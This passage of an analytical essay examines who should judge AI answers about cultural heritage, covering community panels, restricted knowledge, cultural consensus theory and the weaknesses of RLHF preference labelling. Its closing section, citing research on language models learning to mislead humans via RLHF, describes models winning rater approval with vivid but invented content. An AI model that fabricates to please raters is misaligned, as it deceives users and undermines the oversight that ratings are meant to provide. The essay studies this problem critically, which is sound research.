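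A panel therefore needs a way to refuse a whole topic before judging any answers. A developer should not treat the refusal as a missing label and pass the question to a crowdworker with a search engine. Showing the answers to the panel could break the rules, for example if women on a mixed panel read about a men's ceremony. It would be safer to show the people responsible for the knowledge a list of topics and ask which ones the panel may discuss and who should be in the room.

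A Māori specification for AI developers sorts data into three classes, according to Te Ao Māori News' *New Māori data sovereignty framework aims to protect data in AI systems* (2026). Developers may use *noa* data, must consult the guardians before using *tapu* data, and must keep *rāhui* data offline, where the relevant Māori authority decides how to manage it. These rules cover what goes into a system. A model could still describe a rāhui matter it had learned about from an old ethnography, so developers would need to apply similar labels to answers too.

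In the workshops on Indian cultural artifacts in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), participants could rate an image "cannot be shown." This rating meant that the image represented the artifact badly, not that the subject was secret.

People who refuse to disclose secret knowledge may not be believed. In the 1990s a group of Ngarrindjeri women in South Australia opposed a bridge to Hindmarsh Island because of secret women's knowledge about the area. Other Ngarrindjeri women said they had never heard of it, and critics pointed out that the anthropologists Ronald and Catherine Berndt had recorded no such women's tradition. Most of the women who claimed the knowledge would not testify to a royal commission, which concluded in 1995 that the claim was fabricated. In 2001 a federal judge who had heard from some of those women was not satisfied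 that anyone had made it up.

An evaluator who took a vote or searched the literature would probably have sided with the commission. But if a custom restricts knowledge to a few people, most of the community won't know it and will say so. Someone could also invent a custom and claim that it is secret. A developer can leave the topic out without settling whether the claim is true, and users would lose only one answer that nobody urgently needs.

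### A paragraph in no one's dialect

Panel members can also approve something at first and change their minds after a closer look. The Seediq are an Indigenous people from the mountains of central Taiwan. Diff, the Wikimedia movement's blog, describes a 2026 workshop where organizers asked xAI's model Grok to consult the Seediq Wikipedia and translate a paragraph from Chinese. Community members found some odd grammar and wording but judged the result somewhat acceptable.

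On closer inspection, the group noticed that the paragraph mixed features of different dialects. Four dialect communities, Truku, Toda, Tgdaya and Tuda, share one language label. This was one paragraph in a live demonstration, and the organizers couldn't tell whether the model had confused the dialects or the prompt should have named one.

The first verdict makes sense, since a reader who knows the neighbouring dialects can follow a mixture of them. Whether readers can understand a text is a separate question from whether anyone in their community would say it. A panel with a speaker from each dialect community could answer the second question if the developer asked it.

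A model could mix ritual details in the same way. It might describe a wedding that opens as weddings do in one village and ends as they do in another. An evaluator who checked each detail separately would find a tradition-bearer to confirm every one, although nobody has ever held that wedding. She should also ask whether anyone recognizes the whole sequence.

Māori have raised the same worry about dialects. In Te Ao Māori News' *Rangatahi voices at the forefront of Aotearoa's first Indigenous Tech Summit* (2026), the author Sakura Kawakami Potaka-Dewes says that each *iwi*, or tribe, has its own way of speaking and that big technology companies are turning the language into one standard form.

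### Whom to invite

Researchers often use a country as a proxy for a community. In *Cultural Authenticity*, MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort survey answers from people in nine countries about what mattered most in their culture. Architecture came first in every country, with an average of 45%. But when one Japanese respondent listed shrines, temples, visits to graves and a Buddhist festival, the model filed the answer under architecture, events, customs and values, but not religious rituals. Even with better sorting, a national average hides many differences within a country. A Kashmiri participant in Qadri and colleagues' workshops said that what outsiders consider diversity in India, such as including Muslims, is the dominant culture where she comes from.

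Choosing a smaller place doesn't remove the problem, because generations know different things. Elders may be the only people who have seen a rite that lapsed forty years ago, while their grandchildren know what people do now. Ranger's account of colonial "customary law" also suggests that elders are not neutral. Potaka-Dewes wants young Māori to take part wherever people make decisions about AI. In *TALES*, however, only 12 of the 79 annotators who gave their age were 50 or over.

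A panel of only men or only women could miss what the other sex does at a funeral, as Malinowski missed most of what women did at funerals in the Trobriands. If the rite keeps the sexes apart, the developer may need a panel of men and a panel of women that never see each other's answers.

People who emigrated in 1985 may accurately describe weddings as they were then but not as they are today, so the panel should attach a date to their account. Emigrants' children might know less, but they may be more likely than anyone in the village to ask a chatbot about their grandmother's customs. It is reasonable to ask them whether an answer is clear and respectful, and to ask people in the village whether it is true.

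Religious converts can describe rites they have given up very well, but they may be wrong about whether others still practise them. Many Igbo Christians now pray over the kola nut in the name of Jesus, and some Pentecostals reject prayers to ancestors. A convert may insist that "the Igbo" no longer say the old prayer, while an Igbo traditionalist would disagree. Both are Igbo, and some Igbo families still say the prayer while others do not.

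Deciding who speaks for the community is harder when an account affects who owns something. Two clans may each tell a founding story in which their own ancestor arrived first, giving their clan the better claim to a shrine or a piece of land. Members of one clan will correct the model in their own favour, probably in good faith. A developer who knows only that the panel is "from the town" won't notice that the corrections favour one clan.

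No panel of manageable size can include everybody, but a developer can record whom it asked. For example, it can write "three women from one town near Nsukka approved this in 2026" instead of "the Igbo panel approved this." The narrower statement is less impressive, but a reader from the next town can use it to judge how much to rely on the approval.

### Would a panel flatter its own people?

People may prefer a flattering account of themselves, especially if outsiders have insulted them for years. Participants in Qadri and colleagues' Pakistani workshop argued about this. Some wanted pictures of women in Western clothes because they thought traditional dress made the country look backward. Another asked whether they wanted the images to be "very clean," without electricity poles, and decided this would be inaccurate. One thought ambassadors would choose a whitewashed Pakistan, while people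 like themselves wanted the poles and the stray cats.

Participants in *TALES* also objected to praise. When a story said Latur, in Maharashtra, was known for its agricultural prosperity, one pointed out that the district is prone to drought. Another asked why all of Pune would be decorated for one person's wedding.

This is encouraging, but these people had little to lose by being frank. Igbo communities long treated the *osu*, descendants of people dedicated to a deity, as outcasts, and some families still refuse to let their children marry them. A panel with no osu members might sincerely approve an answer that describes this discrimination as over. The best remedy is to include people whom the custom harms and to accept outside evidence about the harm. Nothing in the convention prevents this, since Article 2 covers only heritage compatible with international human rights instruments.

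### Who does the work, and who pays?

Panels also take a lot of their members' time. Each of Ochieng and colleagues' readers had about eight hours of meetings and roughly 60 stories to mark, including practice ones, and received gift vouchers and an internet allowance. Annotators in *TALES* received 1,000 rupees for two hours. Heritage panels would repeatedly need time from the same few elders.

Some communities may reasonably ask why checking AI outputs is their job. Lilly Brown, who heads the Australian Aboriginal publisher Magabala Books, says Meta scraped 37 of the publisher's titles to train AI without the authors' knowledge. In NITV's *Indigenous creatives facing 'double colonisation' at the hands of AI* (2026), she argues that technology companies should be responsible, not under-resourced First Nations organizations. She was talking about copyright, but the argument applies just as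 well to checking a model's errors, where a company that took stories without permission would be asking their owners to correct its retellings.

Proper pay answers part of this objection, but it doesn't help people who can't easily take part. Brown notes that some of Magabala's creators speak English as a third, fourth or fifth language and have trouble getting online. A company that pays a panel may also choose its members and set its questions. In September 2026, UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research centre, convened a meeting on Indigenous data in New York. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) points out that a technology company took part in the meeting alongside the communities that should be setting the terms.

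A community can also decline to evaluate AI outputs. The Seediq Wikipedia has too few people to check machine-written articles, so at the end of a workshop its editors agreed to refuse AI-generated content for now. A developer could similarly wait to offer articles in Seediq until it has found and paid Seediq readers to check them.

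## What follows when scholars, communities and crowdworkers disagree?

No published study appears to have asked crowdworkers, scholars and a community panel to evaluate the same AI answers about heritage, so nobody knows how often they would disagree or which group would catch the most errors. The closest substitute is to compare the faults scholars reported in one study with those community readers reported in another.

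### Two lists of faults

Bu and colleagues sorted the faults in short answers about heritage into eight types. Ochieng and colleagues also identified eight types, after community readers discussed illustrated stories about their own people. The table shows the two lists side by side.

| Problem | Scholars' list | Community readers' list |
|---|---|---|
| A false or invented detail | Detail inaccuracy, cultural misunderstanding, knowledge gap | Hallucination, substitution |
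| A culture boiled down to a cliché | Cultural reductionism | Stereotyping |
| Text so general that it could be about anywhere | Contextual irrelevance | Omission |
| A disputed claim stated as settled | Premature certainty | None |
| One party's version of events | Historical bias, selective narration | None |
| A breach of manners | None | Norm violation |
| The wrong dialect or form of address | None | Register conflation |
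| A correct detail that doesn't belong there | None | Forced insertion |
| A picture that contradicts the text | None | Cross-modal inconsistency |

The scholars' list doesn't cover how a text addresses people or whether its details belong together, so an answer that addresses an elder like a child could still pass. The community readers' list doesn't cover evidence or the past, so none of its types fits an answer that says an American museum "purchased" its Benin Bronzes and plays down the looting.

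The lists differ partly because the groups read different texts. A story about breakfast is unlikely to include a misdated shrine, and a 70-word answer has no picture that its text could contradict. Readers from Benin City would surely have noticed that the looting was left out, and a Chinese archaeologist can tell when a Chinese character in a story talks like a foreigner. The lists are therefore weaker evidence of a difference between the groups than a test of both on the same texts would be.

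One complaint from the community readers suggests that they check texts differently from scholars. A story advised someone to boil *tuwo shinkafa*, a soft rice dish, "instead of frying" it. Boiling is correct, but the Hausa readers objected because they would never fry it. A scholar who breaks a text into separate claims and looks each one up could easily miss this, because the sentence only implies that people fry the dish.

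Neither list has a type for restricted knowledge or for variants, and variants could easily be classed as "substitution", a type on the community readers' list. Ochieng and colleagues use it for details from another community, such as a Zimbabwean food in a Kikuyu story. A reader who applied it to a custom from the next village would be marking a variant as an error.

Crowdworkers have produced no comparable list. The raters in *CulturalFrames* only indicated whether a picture had missed something the description stated or something the culture implied.

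### Four ways to disagree

Disagreements about a model's output can concern fact, interpretation, permission or importance, and the same person shouldn't have the final say on all four. For example, a scholar who marks an answer "wrong" usually means that it is false, while an elder may mean that it is true but nobody should have said it.

Existing tests mix questions of fact with questions of opinion. Some questions in Bu and colleagues' study are true-or-false items, such as whether the Chinese dress Hanfu originated from the Korean dress Hanbok. Another asks what the model thinks of the dispute between Koreans and Chinese over the history of these clothes. About a third of the 1,066 questions are open-ended and "require subjective opinions or discussions," so a scholar's label on an answer to one of them is also partly an opinion.

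#### Fact

In 1996 two people found a skeleton in the Columbia River at Kennewick, Washington. The man had died about 8,500 years earlier. Native American tribes of the region called him the Ancient One, said he was their ancestor and asked to bury him. Several scientists thought from the shape of his skull that he was more like Polynesians or the Ainu of Japan. They sued for the right to study him and won on appeal in 2004.

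In 2015 geneticists published Kennewick Man's genome, which showed that he was more closely related to Native Americans than to any other living people. The Colville tribes, one of the groups claiming him, had given DNA for the comparison. The claimant tribes buried him in 2017. An evaluator in 2005 would have rejected an answer that called him an ancestor of Native Americans if they deferred to the scientists, and accepted it if they deferred to the tribes.

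The side with the better evidence for a particular claim should prevail. In this case the evidence came late, and it doesn't show that communities are generally right about prehistory. Until the evidence is available, the type of claim is a fair guide to who is likely to have it. People who perform a rite know best what they do now. Scholars usually know better when a bronze was cast or how a museum got it. When a whole country shares a custom, such as the Polish Marzanna doll, a crowdworker from that country can describe it as well as anyone.

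#### Interpretation

In the 1960s the American anthropologist Marvin Harris argued that Hindus' refusal to kill cows persists because living cows provide poor farmers with oxen for ploughing, dung for fuel and some milk. Many Hindus would say they protect cows because cows are sacred.

Both can be right, since Harris was explaining why the rule survives and the worshippers are explaining what it means to them. The worshippers should have the final say on what it means to them, though they may well differ among themselves. Neither they nor Harris have special authority on why it survives. Other scholars disputed his figures and reasoning, and that argument depends on evidence about cattle and farms.

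An evaluator can therefore pass an answer that attributes whichever account it gives, but should fail one that offers Harris's theory as "the real reason," because it presents a contested explanation as settled and treats the believers as mistaken about their own beliefs.

#### Permission

Xhosa men in South Africa keep the details of *ulwaluko*, the circumcision and initiation of young men, from women and uninitiated boys. Since the 1990s hundreds of initiates have died in the Eastern Cape, many from infected wounds or dehydration. In 2014 a Dutch doctor who had worked there put photographs of the injuries on a website, and traditional leaders objected that he had broken the secrecy of the rite.

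Neither side disputed that the injuries were real, so more evidence of them would not have settled the disagreement. The men who hold the rite under Xhosa rules should decide questions about the songs, the teaching and the order of the ceremony. Scholars who have read about the rite and crowdworkers who have found it online should have no say in those questions. But the men's authority over the ceremony doesn't entitle them to keep a boy or his parents from learning that some initiation schools are dangerous.

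A model can give a worried parent information about infection, dehydration and where to get help without describing the ceremony. Splitting the answer this way gives each side the part to which it has the better claim, though it won't satisfy some leaders, who would prefer that the model not discuss the subject at all.

#### Importance

Bu and colleagues ask whether turning Hagia Sophia in Istanbul into a mosque will affect its status as a World Heritage site. Suppose a model only has to describe the building in 70 words. Everyone can agree that it was finished as a cathedral in 537, became a mosque in 1453 and a museum in the 1930s, and has been a mosque again since 2020. An art historian may still complain that the answer hardly mentions the dome. A Turkish Muslim may want more about the prayers held there today, and a Greek Orthodox reader may want more about the nine centuries of Christian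 worship.

When evaluators disagree, the needs of the person who asked the question should come first. Someone planning to visit a mosque needs to know that prayer times affect when tourists can enter, even if an art historian is more interested in the dome. Crowdworkers are useful for evaluating such answers because they are more like the people who ask these questions than professors are.

If the heritage belongs to one community, that community's view of what matters in it should count most, following the UNESCO principle that outsiders should not judge its worth. Hagia Sophia matters deeply to at least two communities, and neither can decide for the other. A longer answer that names both communities would be better than settling the disagreement by vote.

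#### Which comes first

One sentence in an AI answer can raise several of these questions at once. A developer should first ask who is permitted to see the answer, because some panel members may not be. Evaluation forms should give judges separate boxes for "false," "disputed," "not to be shared" and "beside the point." With a single box for "wrong," the developer won't know whether to correct the answer, attribute it, delete it or shorten it.

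### Does belonging give knowledge?

People who back one kind of judge over another often appeal to who that judge is. The American sociologist Merton (1972), in *Insiders and Outsiders*, examined this appeal at a time when some scholars in the United States were calling for a "black social science." He called the main argument the doctrine of the Insider. It runs roughly like this:

1. Members of a group learn things about it by living in it.
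2. People outside the group can't learn those things, because their place in society keeps them from it.
3. So members have sole access, or at least privileged access, to the truth about the group.

The first premise is hard to deny. The second is too strong, since outsiders do learn languages, marry into communities and spend decades observing them. The argument therefore supports only the weaker claim that insiders start with an advantage.

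Merton himself objected that everyone belongs to many groups at once, a combination he called a status set. An elder from a town near Nsukka is Igbo, but he is also a man, old, perhaps titled and perhaps Catholic. If being Igbo gives him access to the truth about Igbo funerals, then being a widow should give access to the truth about the widow's part in them, and he lacks that access. Applying the doctrine repeatedly leaves groups of one person, each qualified to speak only about themselves. Merton concluded that any such doctrine based on a single membership is unstable and inadequate.

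Annette Weiner noticed the Trobriand women's wealth that Malinowski had largely passed over. She was a foreigner there, though also an insider of sorts as a woman.

Merton's objection refutes the claim that only the Igbo can judge this. It is compatible with the more modest claim that people who have taken part in a rite know things about it that are hard to learn any other way, which is enough to justify inviting them to evaluate.

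The opposite view, which Merton called the Outsider doctrine, is that outsiders judge better because they are detached from the group and can see what members take for granted or would rather not admit.

Asking someone with no stake in a dispute sometimes works. A historian from elsewhere, for example, can say that neither of two rival clans arrived first. But outsiders may have other interests. A colonial officer wanted to collect taxes without unrest, a professor has a theory to defend, and a crowdworker wants to get to the next task. Outsiders may also know too little about the culture, as when raters in other regions thought simple cooking pots were typical of Southeast Asia. Merton ended by considering what insiders and outsiders gain from exchanging what they know. That seems right for heritage, where either may know something the other doesn't.

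Standpoint theory is a more careful version of the case for insiders. Feminist thinkers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed it from the 1970s and 1980s onwards, partly from Marx's ideas about workers and owners. Its usual premises are these:

1. What people notice depends partly on what they do all day and what others do to them.
2. Powerful people can get by without understanding those below them. Those with less power have to understand both lives, as a servant has to learn her employer's moods.
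3. So, on questions about how power works, people with less of it start with an advantage.
4. The advantage isn't automatic. People turn it into knowledge by comparing their experiences and working out what lies behind them.

The conclusion is that research on an institution should start from the lives of the people at the bottom of it. This claim is narrower than the Insider doctrine because it applies mainly to questions about power and doesn't rule out outsiders understanding.

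Critics of standpoint theory repeat Merton's objection that "women" or "the Igbo" don't share one position. Most defenders now accept this and speak of several standpoints. Critics also ask how anyone can rank one view above another without claiming a neutral view, if every view is partial. A defender can reply that people routinely compare rival accounts of a particular event by seeing which explains more of the evidence. The philosopher Uma Narayan, who has some sympathy with the theory, warned against romanticizing oppression. Oppression can also keep people from schooling and records, and moving between two views of the world can leave them feeling that they belong to neither.

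Standpoint theory helps little with many questions about heritage, such as how many lobes a kola nut has, because the answers have little to do with power. It is more useful for the Benin Bronzes, because the descendants of the people who lost them have had good reason to remember how they were taken. It also applies within a community. A widow, or one of the *osu* whom other Igbo treated as outcasts, may see things in a custom that the titled elder who explains it to visitors has never needed to notice. The theory therefore supports putting such people on the panel, but not simply deferring to the community's leaders.

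Belonging to a community gives people a chance to learn its traditions, but not everyone takes it. Members have standing to evaluate a model's description of their ancestors and ceremonies because they live with the consequences if strangers believe it, however much or little they know about the rites themselves.

Developers should therefore test judges for competence, but it makes no sense to require a test for standing. A competence test needs an answer key, though, and nobody has one for most oral traditions.

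### Finding the answer key from agreement

The anthropologist James Boster walked Aguaruna people in Peru through their gardens and asked them to name each manioc plant. He found that those who agreed most with others also gave the most consistent answers when he asked again, and took this as a sign that agreement reflected knowledge. By this measure, women knew more than men, and competence varied a good deal even though everyone he asked was a member of the community.

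Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, turned this idea into a mathematical model, now called cultural consensus theory. The model uses only people's answers to estimate how much each person knows and what the right answers are. The University of Manchester's *cultural consensus analysis* compares this to losing the answer key to a test and, under the right conditions, recovering it from the test-takers' answers.

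The model assumes that all the raters share one culture, so each question has one right answer for everybody, and that they answer independently. It also assumes that each rater has a fixed competence *D*, the probability of knowing the answer to any question, which implies that the questions are equally hard. In simulations, Romney and colleagues found that even fairly large differences in difficulty did little harm.

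A rater who doesn't know an answer guesses among the options. On five-option questions, a rater with a competence of 0.7 will know 70% of the answers and guess a fifth of the remaining 30% correctly, so she will get 76% right.

Two raters with competences *D*<sub>1</sub> and *D*<sub>2</sub> can give the same answer in several ways:

- Both know it, with probability *D*<sub>1</sub>*D*<sub>2</sub>.
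- One knows it and the other guesses it, with probability *D*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *D*<sub>2</sub>)/*L* + *D*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *D*<sub>1</sub>)/*L*.
- Neither knows it and they happen to guess alike, with probability (1 − *D*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *D*<sub>2</sub>)/*L*.

Adding these up and simplifying gives the probability of a match, *M*:

*M* = *D*<sub>1</sub>*D*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *D*<sub>1</sub>*D*<sub>2</sub>)/*L*

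Turned round, this becomes

*D*<sub>1</sub>*D*<sub>2</sub> = (*LM* − 1)/(*L* − 1)

The right-hand side is the share of answers that match, corrected for guessing. It equals the product of the two competences, and an evaluator can calculate it without knowing any of the right answers.

One pair of raters gives one equation with two unknowns, which isn't enough. Three raters give three equations. Suppose that three elders from one town each answer 100 yes/no questions about its funerals. The first and second match on 74 questions, the first and third on 70, and the second and third on 65. With *L* = 2, the corrected agreements are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30, so

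*D*<sub>1</sub>*D*<sub>2</sub> = 0.48, *D*<sub>1</sub>*D*<sub>3</sub> = 0.40, *D*<sub>2</sub>*D*<sub>3</sub> = 0.30

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives *D*<sub>1</sub> squared = 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64. The first elder's competence is therefore 0.8, and the other two are 0.6 and 0.5. With more than three raters, there are more equations than unknowns, and software finds the competences that fit them best.

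The competences then serve as weights for working out the answers. Allowing for lucky guesses, these three elders are right 90%, 80% and 75% of the time. Suppose that the first says yes to a question and the others say no. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the answer is yes is

(0.9 × 0.2 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.75) = 0.43

A simple majority vote would record "no." The model also rates "no" as more likely, but only slightly, so a sensible evaluator would ask a fourth elder.

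Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true/false general-knowledge questions. These questions had an answer key, so the researchers could check the results. The method's estimates of the students' competence correlated at 0.93 with their real scores (corrected for guessing), and it recovered the right answer to 39 of the 40 questions. With only four of the students, two good and two weak, it still recovered 37.

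Small panels can therefore be enough if the assumptions hold. Romney and colleagues calculated that nine raters with an average competence of 0.7 would settle at least 95% of true/false questions with 99% confidence. At an average of 0.5, it would take 23 raters.

Evaluators can easily lose their independence without noticing. Ochieng and colleagues' readers marked their stories alone before discussing them, so their solo marks are the kind of data the theory requires. If the readers had conferred first, their agreement would have partly reflected who was persuasive. Panel members should therefore record their answers individually before any discussion.

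### When agreement misleads

As a group, the 41 students got only one question wrong, which asked whether the star of *Spartacus* had the surname Burton. Most said yes. The star was Kirk Douglas, and they were perhaps thinking of Richard Burton, who starred in other Roman epics of those years. Romney and colleagues comment that nobody can guard against such errors completely.

This is rare for general knowledge but could be common for heritage. The model assumes that people who don't know an answer guess at random, but outsiders who don't know a tradition often have a stereotype of it instead, and they may well have the same one.

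Two outsiders who answer yes/no questions about a village's customs from the same stereotype might match 95% of the time. Their agreement, corrected for guessing, would be 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.90. If they are equally competent, the estimated competence of each is the square root of 0.90, or about 0.95, which would rate them both as excellent informants.

If an elder who knows the customs perfectly also answers, and agrees with each outsider on 60% of the questions, her corrected agreement with each of them is 0.20. Her estimated competence is then 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. The method would accept the outsiders' answer wherever they agreed with each other against her. No one could detect the mistake from the three sets of answers alone, because two experts and one beginner could have given the same ones.

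Romney and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not robust when informants "know" incorrect answers. Shared sources cause the same problem as shared stereotypes. Crowdworkers who all find the same web page will agree closely, and so will scholars who all learned about the Dogon from Griaule.

The method would also work poorly for a dispute like the one over Hindmarsh Island. The few people who hold restricted knowledge would look incompetent because their extra knowledge leads them to disagree with everyone else.

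Even when all its assumptions hold, the theory recovers only what a group believes. That is enough for a question like "What does a five-lobed nut mean in this town?", because the right answer is whatever people there take it to mean. But a whole town can be wrong about the age of its shrine. Agreement can help establish facts about present customs and what they mean to the people who keep them, though it doesn't amount to permission to describe them.

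### One consensus or several?

The theory includes a check on its first assumption, that everyone shares one answer key. The evaluator runs a factor analysis, which looks for the fewest underlying factors that reproduce the pattern in the corrected agreements. If everyone does share one answer key, a single factor (competence) should explain most of that pattern. The first factor should be several times as large as the second, and nobody should have a negative score on it.

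Romney and colleagues demonstrated this with data from a Guatemalan town, where Weller had asked 24 people which of 27 diseases were contagious. The first factor explained 69% of the variance and the second 8%, with no negative scores, so the townspeople evidently shared a set of beliefs about contagion. Their average competence was 0.82.

She also asked which diseases needed "hot" remedies and which "cold," a distinction that anthropologists have often described in Latin America. This time the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people who answered had negative scores on the first. To check whether the town contained two camps with opposite beliefs, Romney and colleagues analysed the 12 people with positive scores separately. That group failed the test too, so the researchers concluded that the informants had no coherent shared beliefs about which diseases needed hot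 or cold medicine. An ethnographer who had asked only one talkative informant could have recorded a complete system without discovering that others didn't share it.

The test is good at detecting a missing consensus but much weaker at detecting two traditions that mostly agree. Suppose six elders come from one village and three from another. All nine know their own customs perfectly, and the villages differ on 10 of 100 yes/no questions. Elders from different villages still give the same answer 90% of the time, which is an agreement of 0.8 after correcting for chance. The first factor is then about ten times as large as the second, so the data easily pass the test.

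The method would adopt the larger village's answer to all ten questions with near certainty and score the other three elders as slightly less competent. It would count every variant from the smaller village as an error. An evaluator could still spot the problem, because all three elders "miss" the same ten questions, whereas forgetful people would usually miss different ones. It is worth checking for this pattern before trusting the answer key, and analysing the villages separately if it appears. Later versions of the theory can also estimate more than one answer key from the same data.

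### Language models as informants

*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applied the theory to language models using the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about matters such as religion, corruption and happiness. Ten models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen, answered questions from 12 subject areas as people from each of ten countries would. Each model got six differently worded prompts, which produced 60 sets of answers per country.

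Pothugunta and Lalor first analyzed the models and the human respondents together, as if the models were members of the society. Models scored higher than humans in some areas, such as views on corruption, while humans scored highest in others, including happiness and migration. The researchers warn that a high score means the answers were close to the majority's and should not be read as better cultural knowledge.

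They then worked out the humans' consensus and the models' consensus separately and compared them in two ways. One measure is the share of questions on which the two consensus answers match. The other is how much more of the variance the first factor explains among models than among humans, which shows whether the models agree with each other more tightly than people do. They describe three patterns:

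- **Consensus inflation.** On religious values in five ethnically diverse countries, the models' answer matched the human one on every question. But the models' first factor explained 17 percentage points more of the variance, so they made the society look more united than it was.
- **Heterogeneity gap.** On science and technology in the same countries, only 36% of the answers matched, yet the models agreed with one another more than people did, by 20 points.
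- **Consensus gap.** On happiness in five less diverse countries, 36% matched and the models agreed less than people did, by about 31 points.

The study is a useful demonstration, but its agreement figures call for caution because the theory requires independent informants. Six prompts to one model are hardly independent of each other, and several of the ten models come from the same family. Some of the measured agreement may therefore come from counting near-copies.

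The survey also doesn't fit the model well. Romney and colleagues designed the model for shared beliefs with right answers and said that preferences would need a different one. A person's neighbours can't know better than she does how happy she feels. Pothugunta and Lalor also take the absolute value of each score on the first factor, so under the formula as written, a respondent who consistently answered the opposite of everyone else could get a high competence rating. Romney and colleagues treat negative scores as a sign that the model doesn't apply.

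The study also does not separate groups within a country. It labels ethnically diverse countries such as Malaysia and Peru "multi-culture" but still gives each one a single consensus per subject. If Malays and Chinese Malaysians answered differently, the consensus would blend their answers.

The 12 areas don't include folklore or ritual, but consensus inflation is the pattern to look for in both. Igbo writers disagree about whether a kola nut with six lobes is a great blessing or bad luck. If ten models all called it a blessing, they would score as excellent informants under the theory, while the Igbo would score lower because they disagree with each other.

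## Why do standard preference-labelling pipelines miss these errors?

Unlike cultural consensus theory, which gives more weight to people who seem to know more, preference labelling usually gives every rater the same weight, although few will know the tradition in question. Developers use the labels to train a reward model, which they then use to train the language model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

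In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and whether the reward model predicts that approval. Training directly raises only the predicted approval. An answer that describes a made-up rite can therefore score well as long as it looks right to someone in a hurry.

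### From prompt to label

The developer first collects prompts from users and generates others with a model, and few of them will be about folk ritual. If one prompt in 10,000 concerned Igbo customs, a set of 100,000 comparisons would include ten. That is too few to teach a reward model about the customs around kola nuts, so it will score answers about them by the qualities that labellers preferred in comparisons about recipes, diets and job applications.

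The language model then writes two answers to each prompt, and on heritage questions both are often wrong. In the Igbo study by Uzor and colleagues, only 4% of the English answers were correct. If two answers to the same question went wrong independently, both would be wrong 92% of the time. Answers from one model tend to share mistakes, so the true figure is probably higher. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the eight models, the same calculation gives about 55%. When both answers are wrong, a rater who has to pick one will probably pick the better-written one, and the label records it as the preferred answer.

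Raters also have little time. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reprints a Guardian investigation by Varsha Bansal into the contractors who rate Google's Gemini. One rater's limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15, in which she had to read, check and rate answers of about 500 words each. Reading two such answers takes about four minutes. If each makes ten checkable claims, she has 33 seconds left per claim, which may be enough to look up a cathedral's architect but not to find anyone from a town near Nsukka. *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* (Popular Science, 2023) cites a Bloomberg report that Google's raters sometimes had only three minutes.

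Raters who know they can't judge an answer may not be allowed to skip it. Google's guidelines used to let Gemini raters skip a task, and in fact told them to, if they lacked critical expertise. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, Google changed the guidelines in December 2024 and told raters not to skip specialized prompts, but to rate the parts they understood and note that they didn't know the field. Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, so the change wouldn't necessarily affect accuracy.

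That is a fair reply if Google separates raters' opinions about style from their opinions about truth. If it doesn't, the ratings could mislead. A rater who has never heard of a five-lobed kola nut can still like the tone and layout of an answer about one. If she gives a single overall rating, her liking for the layout also counts in favour of what the answer says about the buried lobe.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) estimated how much each of ten kinds of error lowers an overall rating of this kind. One group of crowdworkers gave 900 texts an overall score from 1 to 5, and another group marked the same texts for errors. In a regression on these data, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

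This weighting puts honest answers about heritage at a disadvantage. When a model admits it doesn't know how one town interprets a six-lobed nut, raters see a partial refusal, which they penalise more than a factual error. If the model makes up an interpretation instead, the rater probably won't notice the error. The texts in this study were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, so the weights could differ for questions about ritual.

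### Counting the votes

Suppose a model writes two answers about an Igbo wedding, a plain one that is correct and a vivid one that includes an invented rite. One rater in ten spots the invention and votes for the plain answer. The other raters can't tell, and 65% of them prefer the vivid one. These shares are assumptions, since nobody seems to have measured them for answers about cultural heritage.

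The vivid answer wins 0.9 × 0.65 = 58.5% of single votes. Some developers collect three votes on each pair and keep the majority. If *p* is the chance of winning one vote, the chance of winning at least two of three is

*p*<sup>3</sup> + 3*p*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*)

If each rater has a probability of *p* = 0.585 of preferring the invention, taking a majority vote makes it more likely to win: 63% of the time with three raters and 66% with five. Majority votes are good at cancelling out random mistakes, but most of these raters miss the same error.

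Even if a developer makes sure that one of the three raters knows Igbo weddings, the other two outvote her whenever both prefer the vivid but invented answer, which happens 0.65 × 0.65 = 42% of the time. Adding two more unqualified raters would raise that to 56%. If the developer keeps only the winning answer, nobody can see that the one informed rater voted against it.

A rater who can spot the invention may also look like a poor worker. On pairs like this one, she agrees with a randomly chosen rater only 41.5% of the time, compared with about 53% for a rater who can't. A contractor who dropped the raters with the lowest agreement would drop her first.

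Some of Google's raters had to resolve disagreements in consensus meetings. One told The Guardian that in practice the more domineering of the two raters "bullied the other into changing their answers." Casilli told the newspaper that people with more cultural capital or more motivation may sway such decisions. An elder who speaks hesitant English could easily lose an argument about his own town's weddings to a confident graduate.

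### What the reward model learns

Developers commonly turn the votes into rewards with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a reward *r* and assumes that the chance of answer *A* beating answer *B* is

P(*A* beats *B*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

With equal rewards, each answer has a 50% chance. The further *A*'s reward rises above *B*'s, the closer its chance gets to 100%. During training, the developer adjusts the reward model until its rewards make the recorded votes as likely as possible. Turning the formula round gives the reward difference that fits a given share of votes:

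*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub> = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

For the invented rite, *p* is 0.585 and the difference is about 0.34. If the developer trains on three-rater majorities instead, the difference grows to about 0.52.

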